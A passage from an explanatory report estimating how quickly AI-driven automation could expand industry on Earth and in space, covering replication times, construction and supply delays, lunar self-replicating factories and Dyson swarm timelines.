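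In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. Their argument is similar to Binder's.

The third stage relies on machines small enough to assemble materials from tiny parts, perhaps atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, based on how manufacturing has improved with experience and on how fast living things reproduce. Small machines can work faster because their parts have less far to move. An engineer commenting on Binder's series estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. He noted that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, would not speed up in the same way.

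Biology offers faster examples. Under ideal conditions, cyanobacteria double in less than a day and some simple plants in a couple of days. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the interviewer objects that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so an industrial economy might take years to double. Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replies that much of this slowness comes from having to find food and learn skills. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks, and a trained AI system can be copied without being trained again.

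The bacteria show that no law of physics prevents a system from collecting sunlight and copying itself within a day, but not that a system able to make steel, chips and power lines could do the same. Algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. The chicken is a weaker example, because it grows quickly only where fields, feed mills and heated barns already exist, and an industrial economy has to copy the equivalent of the whole farm. We also can't use these organisms to estimate how long people or AI would need to invent comparable machines, since the organisms took billions of years to evolve.

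### Construction, mining and permits

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment comes into use *T* years after the economy makes it, the growth rate satisfies

g = k e^(−gT)

where *k* is the growth rate without the delay. Take an economy that would double in one year without delays. A one-year delay lengthens that to 19 months. If its factories become ten times as productive, it could double in five weeks without delays, but with them it still needs five and a half months.

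Slow construction is therefore a strong objection to the idea that industry could double in weeks, but a weaker objection to doubling in a year or two. In Binder's full model, a two-year delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. The two-year delay represents buildings that take about four years to complete, because builders add materials gradually.

Power supply may be harder to expand. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* reports that developers often complete data centres within two or three years, that many of these need more than a gigawatt, and that utilities have never had to meet demand of this size so quickly. Queues for parts cause some of the delay in expanding supply. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one. Robots could help clear the backlog, but an investment boom would lengthen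 it first.

Metals look unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is the hardest common metal to supply, because the average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and now contains 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, mining each ton would take twice as much equipment. He finds that costlier metals barely slow growth, since mining is a small part of industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. But these costs are for mines already in operation, and a new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

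Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building five times today's stock of buildings and machines would take more than what is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that keeps doubling would have to switch to solar or nuclear power, for which Binder calculates longer doubling times.

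His estimate of four to eight months also assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay, including the wait for permits. Shulman argues that some governments would allow rapid building if it made their people vastly richer, and gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. This is plausible for a single factory or power plant. But a small country would have to import machine tools and chips until it could make its own, so it would also need other governments to allow the exports.

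### Robots and customers

Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *The Future of Humanoid Robots* by Robots in Life, a website that compiles industry estimates. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that converting car factories could raise production to a billion a year within five years. Starting from 13,000, production would have to double 16 times, or once every 3.7 months. Binder cites a more cautious estimate from Epoch AI that a surge in demand could raise production to between 5 and 15 million a year by 2030. Production would still have to double every six to seven months, whereas production of established kinds of robot has taken 10 to 16 months to double.

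Car factories can't supply all the parts, either. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most expensive components are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore examines the supply of components as well as the time it takes to build factories.

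Todd assumes that a robot costs about $100,000 today and that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Reaching Binder's $30,000 would then take only five or six doublings. Reliability may be a bigger problem. Many factories want machines that work 99.99% of the time, because stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that one manufacturer, Agility, has reached that level in some specific jobs but not with a general-purpose robot. All the doubling times above assume that AI has solved the reliability problem.

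The economy would also need buyers for its output. Factories can sell machines to other factories for a while, but investors will only pay for these if they expect a use for the final output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand on that scale would be enough for output to double three or four times, and armies and data centres could absorb more.

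People who want more goods may still be unable to pay for them if robots replace most workers and a few owners receive nearly all the income. Governments could prevent this by redistributing income. Consumption can also rise while the economy grows. In Binder's model, if people consume half of the economy's output, both output and consumption still double every 20 months.

### Whether such growth is likely

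A note accompanying the Effective Altruism Forum repost of Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the calculations, which assume full automation of physical work and give no probability that it will happen. They also find the fastest path open to a planner who directs investment towards growth, but real investors and governments may want other things.

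Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold (over four doublings) before labour ran short. This is the ceiling from Amdahl's law and, like Benjamin Jones's ceilings, it assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task.

Binder's main reply about likelihood is that countries compete. If the United States banned automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production, including of weapons. He concludes that even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from building or importing the robots. Davidson and MacAskill add, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that authoritarian governments might have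 an advantage in this race.

Binder's simplest model supports the idea that a few determined investors would be enough. If they put 13% of American output into a fully automated sector, total output doubles in about five years. Even with 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve, because the sector reinvests everything it makes.

Competition gives governments a strong motive to expand industry quickly, but some may be unable to get the most advanced chips. Only a few companies in a few countries make these chips and the machines that produce them, and competition also gives governments a reason to refuse to sell them to rivals. The countries that control those supplies could delay an industrial explosion elsewhere for years, though they would find it much harder to agree not to start one themselves.

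## Space: from launch vehicles to self-replicating probes

An industry that kept doubling would eventually need more metal and sunlight than Earth can supply. Forecasts of what AI could do in space cover four different goals: making launch cheap, establishing a lasting settlement on Mars, creating an industry that builds itself from lunar or asteroid material, and collecting enough energy around the Sun to send probes to other stars.

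### How long people would take without AI

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, put the typical price of reaching low Earth orbit at about $10,000 a kilogram, using figures from around 2010. At its advertised price, SpaceX's Falcon 9 now costs roughly $3,000 to $4,000 a kilogram. If the price kept falling at that rate, about 7% a year, it would take another 50 years to reach $100 a kilogram. But two prices are weak evidence of a trend, and a fully reusable rocket, which SpaceX intends Starship to be, could make the price fall faster.

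AI may lower launch costs by creating demand for launches as well as by designing rockets. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that SpaceX applied in early 2026 to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. If each weighed a tonne, launching a million would take 10,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Forethought's first impression is that orbit is very unlikely to host more than a tenth of new data-centre capacity in the next few years.

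The American and Chinese governments have set dates for landing people on the Moon, but not for settling Mars. An American executive order of December 2025 called for a crewed Moon landing by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030. China aims to land astronauts by 2030. In February 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, and that one on Mars would take more than 20. He expects robots to do much of the work, so this isn't strictly a no-AI forecast. He also tends to be optimistic about dates. In 2017 he aimed to send people to Mars in 2024.

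Do the Math's essay *2025: A Space Absurdity* argues that people will probably never settle in space. It says that half as many people go into orbit each year as three or four decades ago, and that nobody has found a reason to live in space that would justify the cost.

For the other two goals, the longest projection comes from Robert Freeland, an engineer who works on starship designs. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes his four waves of expansion. Chemical and ion rockets are used until about 2050. Nuclear fission then powers cargo ships until about 2200, while people build habitats in high Earth orbit, mostly from lunar material. Fusion takes settlers to the inner planets by 2500. They reach the outer planets only after that, and mine them for helium-3, a fuel for better starships. Settlers would need 20,000 years to use the Solar System fully.

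Freeland bases the expansion on human population growth, which may soon stop. Basing it on energy use gives a different result. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and if that grew by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's total output in about 3,100 years. Machines could also build an industry in space without waiting for settlers.

| Goal | Time without AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at $100 a kilogram | about 50 years | price trend since 2010 |
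| Lasting Mars settlement | more than 20 years, or never | Musk; Do the Math |
| Industry using lunar material | between 2050 and 2200 | Freeland |
| Starships fuelled from the outer planets | after 2500 | Freeland |

### Getting to Mars and staying alive

Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months, and the journey takes six to nine months. Suppose a lander arrives seven months after launch and engineers then need four years to build a better one. The new lander is ready in month 55, misses the window in month 52, and leaves in month 78. If AI and robots cut the four years to ten months, it can leave in month 26. A series of five landers then takes under 9 years from first launch to last, instead of 26. Cutting the ten months to zero would save no more time, because each lander would still have to wait for the next window.

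Engineers who have to examine equipment after it comes home would progress more slowly. A round trip takes about two and a half years, so they would miss the next window and could launch only every 52 months. Sending many designs in the same window would help, and spacecraft with more powerful engines could leave at other times, but both depend on cheap launch.

Life support also needs long tests. According to Do the Math, the International Space Station recycles less than half of its oxygen and about 90% of its water, and a supply ship arrives roughly every 45 days. NASA has reported recycling 98% of the water, which would cut the loss to a fifth of what Do the Math's figure implies. But no sealed environment has kept people alive for longer than 16 months, and the one that lasted that long used up some of its initial stocks.

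The space station is weak evidence about what is possible, because its designers knew that supplies could reach it within days. Still, testing more copies at once doesn't shorten a test for wear. A system for a two-and-a-half-year mission needs a test of that length, so testing three successive versions would take seven and a half years.

Radiation is a slower danger. Do the Math estimates that about 25 years on the surface of the Moon or Mars would double a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Settlers could avoid most of the dose by living under a few metres of soil, which would require digging more than new technology.

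The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) discusses AI in an appendix but doesn't estimate how many years it might save. It predicts that AI agents will act as a virtual support team for astronauts. That would be useful on Mars, where a message to Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive and the reply takes as long again. Astronauts might also train humanoid robots in tasks that nobody can rehearse properly on Earth, and the robots could continue the work after the crew left.

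The National Academies also warn that an AI system on another planet may encounter conditions absent from its training data. A system that engineers had rated as ready would then effectively drop back to an earlier stage of development, and if the fix requires new hardware, the 26-month wait begins again.

### Starting an industry on the Moon

Around 2012, Metzger and colleagues at NASA studied how little equipment people could land on the Moon and still end up with an industry that needed nothing from Earth. A 1980 NASA study had designed a factory of about 100 tonnes that would copy itself. Metzger and colleagues would start with 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots, which operators on Earth would control at first.

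This first set can't copy itself. It builds a second generation that is cruder and two and a half times as heavy, because the only available metals are poor alloys from lunar soil. Later generations make better materials and more of their own parts. Electronics still come from Earth until the fifth generation can make its own chips. If chips always had to come from Earth, imports would grow as fast as the industry and soon cost too much.

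With six steps of two years each, operators have to land between 12 and 41 tonnes in total. If they land 12 tonnes, they end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. If they land 41 tonnes, they end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots, because the machines work at full speed throughout. Metzger and colleagues then suppose that the industry moves to the asteroids and triples its energy use every year, in which case it would use more energy than the United States within 11 years.

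Those results depend heavily on how quickly the machines make parts. The main cases assume that printers produce 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speed, a generation of machines might take ten years to build the next. Adding printers helps only up to a point, since the industry must copy the printers too. If sunlight lets the equipment run for only 40% of each lunar month instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

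Launch is a small part of the expense. Landing 12 tonnes would take about $0.5 billion in launch costs, at $10,000 a kilogram and with four kilograms in low orbit for each one landed. Metzger and colleagues leave out the cost of developing the equipment and paying the operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a crewed lunar outpost to support the work would take about 22% of the civil space budgets of the space station's partner countries, and that the outpost and industrial equipment together would take less than 30%.

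Nor is this a no-AI timeline. The later generations need robots that learn from experience, which Metzger and colleagues expected by about 2030.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation for the largest goal comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens. They make two broad assumptions: people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and they can automate any task they can perform.

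Their probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. They settle on 30 grams for the replicator, including its AI, because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

A launcher at home accelerates the probe, but the probe has to carry the fuel to slow itself down. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it needs:

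Δv = c × tanh((u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁))

where Δv is the speed to lose, *c* the speed of light, *u* the effective speed of the exhaust, *m₀* the mass before braking and *m₁* the 30 grams that remain. Armstrong and Sandberg round the results up.

| Engine | Exhaust speed, share of *c* | Cruising speed, share of *c* | Mass of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 4% | 50% | 35 tonnes |
| Fusion | 8.4% | 80% | 15 tonnes |
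| Antimatter | 57% | 99% | 5 kg |

The fusion version could reach about 760 million galaxies. Collectors around the whole Sun could supply enough energy to send two probes to each galaxy in six hours, which gives the paper its title. With the 500-tonne replicator, supplying the energy would take 11,400 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg imagine collecting that energy with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun and built from material taken from Mercury. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to lift material into space, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

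On these figures, a collector supplies enough energy to lift the material for another of the same size in under three days, and for about 670 in five years. The full swarm needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which is less than 670⁶, so six five-year batches are enough. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four.

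Those 31 years cover only construction, and they begin once people have AI and self-replicating machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect to become available "over the next few millennia". The journeys to the farthest galaxies then take billions of years.

The speed of light also limits missions to much nearer destinations. Light takes 4.4 years to reach us from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Even a probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light would need almost nine years to get there and send back a picture.

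### Heat and the size of the swarm

Near the end of the plan, the collectors would beam a large part of the Sun's output to Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all that energy turned into heat, the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If builders keep the surface at that temperature, and half the energy they use there becomes heat, dismantling the planet takes about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin, where much of the rock would melt, it takes about 850 years.

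This is a sound objection to finishing the swarm in 31 years, but the fusion probes would not need a complete swarm. One a thousandth as large could supply the energy for all of them in about eight months. On the same assumptions about heat, lifting a thousandth of Mercury at 2,000 kelvin would take less than a year and a half.

Builders could also mine asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and scattered. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. If half of it became collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, they would have to be as thin as an iron film about 0.004 millimetres thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a thinner film, but it needs struts.

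### The dispute over 20 to 60 years

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a full Dyson swarm would definitely take between 20 and 60 years to build. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment where this confidence came from. He pointed out that a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years, ignoring heat. The author replied that the range was a subjective opinion, based partly on an unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

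Most of the disagreement comes down to the five years allowed for turning raw material into working collectors. We can vary it with the delay equation used for factories on Earth, keeping Armstrong and Sandberg's other numbers and leaving out heat:

| Time to process each batch | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 years | 36 years |
| 10 years | 63 years |

The middle row gives a slightly longer time than the published 31 years because this version treats construction as continuous. A range of 20 to 60 years corresponds to processing times of roughly 2.5 to 9.5 years. Kokotajlo's monthly doubling would require about four months.

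The post's author now thinks that days or weeks might be enough with advanced robots, but that a shortage of some rare material could then limit the speed. Energy matters less than processing time. If a tenth as much energy went into lifting material, the time needed would rise only from 36 years to about 59.

All these figures apply only once the machines exist. Another commenter compared today's space-mining research to a medieval blacksmith's forge, and the self-replicating factory to a modern battery plant. AI might develop such a factory quickly, but we can't infer how quickly from the doubling time.

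Forecasters seem to doubt that a Dyson swarm would be under construction five years after AGI. The 46 users who answered this question on the forecasting website Metaculus gave it a 0.3% chance (will_aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*). That is a small group, and some of them may have had in mind an AGI much weaker than the AI in the boldest forecasts.

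### Cotra's near-light-speed spacecraft

Cotra, who also made the claim about 10,000 years of progress by 2050, expects results much sooner. Epoch AI quotes her as saying that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two.

How plausible this is depends on whether "develop" means designing the craft or launching one. Accelerating a one-kilogram craft to 99% of the speed of light takes about 150 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as the world generates in two days. The difficulty is delivering that energy to the craft. Even accelerating at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, the craft would need about 550 million kilometres to reach that speed, nearly four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. For about 35 minutes, it would also absorb more than ten times the power humanity now uses.

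A laser could push the craft without a track, but the beam would have to stay focused on the craft over that whole distance. Gentler acceleration takes less power but a longer run-up. A one-gram craft needs only a thousandth of the power, so Cotra's claim is easiest to believe for something very small, or for a design whose launcher nobody has built yet. Much of the difficulty would disappear if AI could also build power stations in space within months, but that requires a separate forecast.

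### Specifying the technology and the AI

In their Epoch AI essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho propose specifying both the technology and the AI before estimating how long development would take. Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local material and sends the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. They would then vary the assumptions, for instance by letting the AI workers think a hundred times faster, to see which ones affect the estimate.

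Superintelligent AI may work in ways that nobody can foresee, but Denain and Ho argue that we can still learn from considering weaker AI. If a billion AI systems at the level of human experts could build something within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the weaker systems couldn't, we learn less, because the smarter ones might find another way.

We can try the method on the sixth generation of lunar industry described by Metzger and colleagues, which makes everything it needs, including chips. We assume the AI systems do design work ten times as fast as people and can control robots as skilled as a human mechanic, but can't speed up tests.

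Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would need 10 years to design the first equipment, 5 to test it, and another 10 to redesign it between generations. The printing time can be calculated from the study. Six successive copies of the equipment, of differing weights, total about 73 tonnes, and the construction machinery and building supports add 90 tonnes. The first set has eight printers, which at 0.5 kilograms an hour each make about 24.5 tonnes a year. If later generations print no faster, printing everything takes 6.6 years.

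| Printer speed, kg an hour | People alone, years | With AI, years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 28 | 10 | 2.7 |

If AI also found a way to raise the speed from 0.1 to 1.0, perhaps by casting most parts in moulds, the 58 years would fall to 10, a multiplier of 5.6. AI that thought a hundred times as fast as people, instead of ten times, would save less than two years in any row. The industry could finish sooner than the table shows if it built extra printers early on, but would take longer if it had to wait for spare parts from Earth.

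Denain and Ho defend this kind of engineering forecast with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before this was possible. Denain and Ho acknowledge that they picked these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failures.

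NASA's self-replicating lunar factory belongs on that list for now. The 1980 study specified the weight of the factory's paving, mining and repair robots, and 46 years later nobody has landed any of them. This delay doesn't show that the design is impossible. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation was correct for four decades before any rocket reached space. In both cases, the physics gave little indication of when anyone would fund the work.
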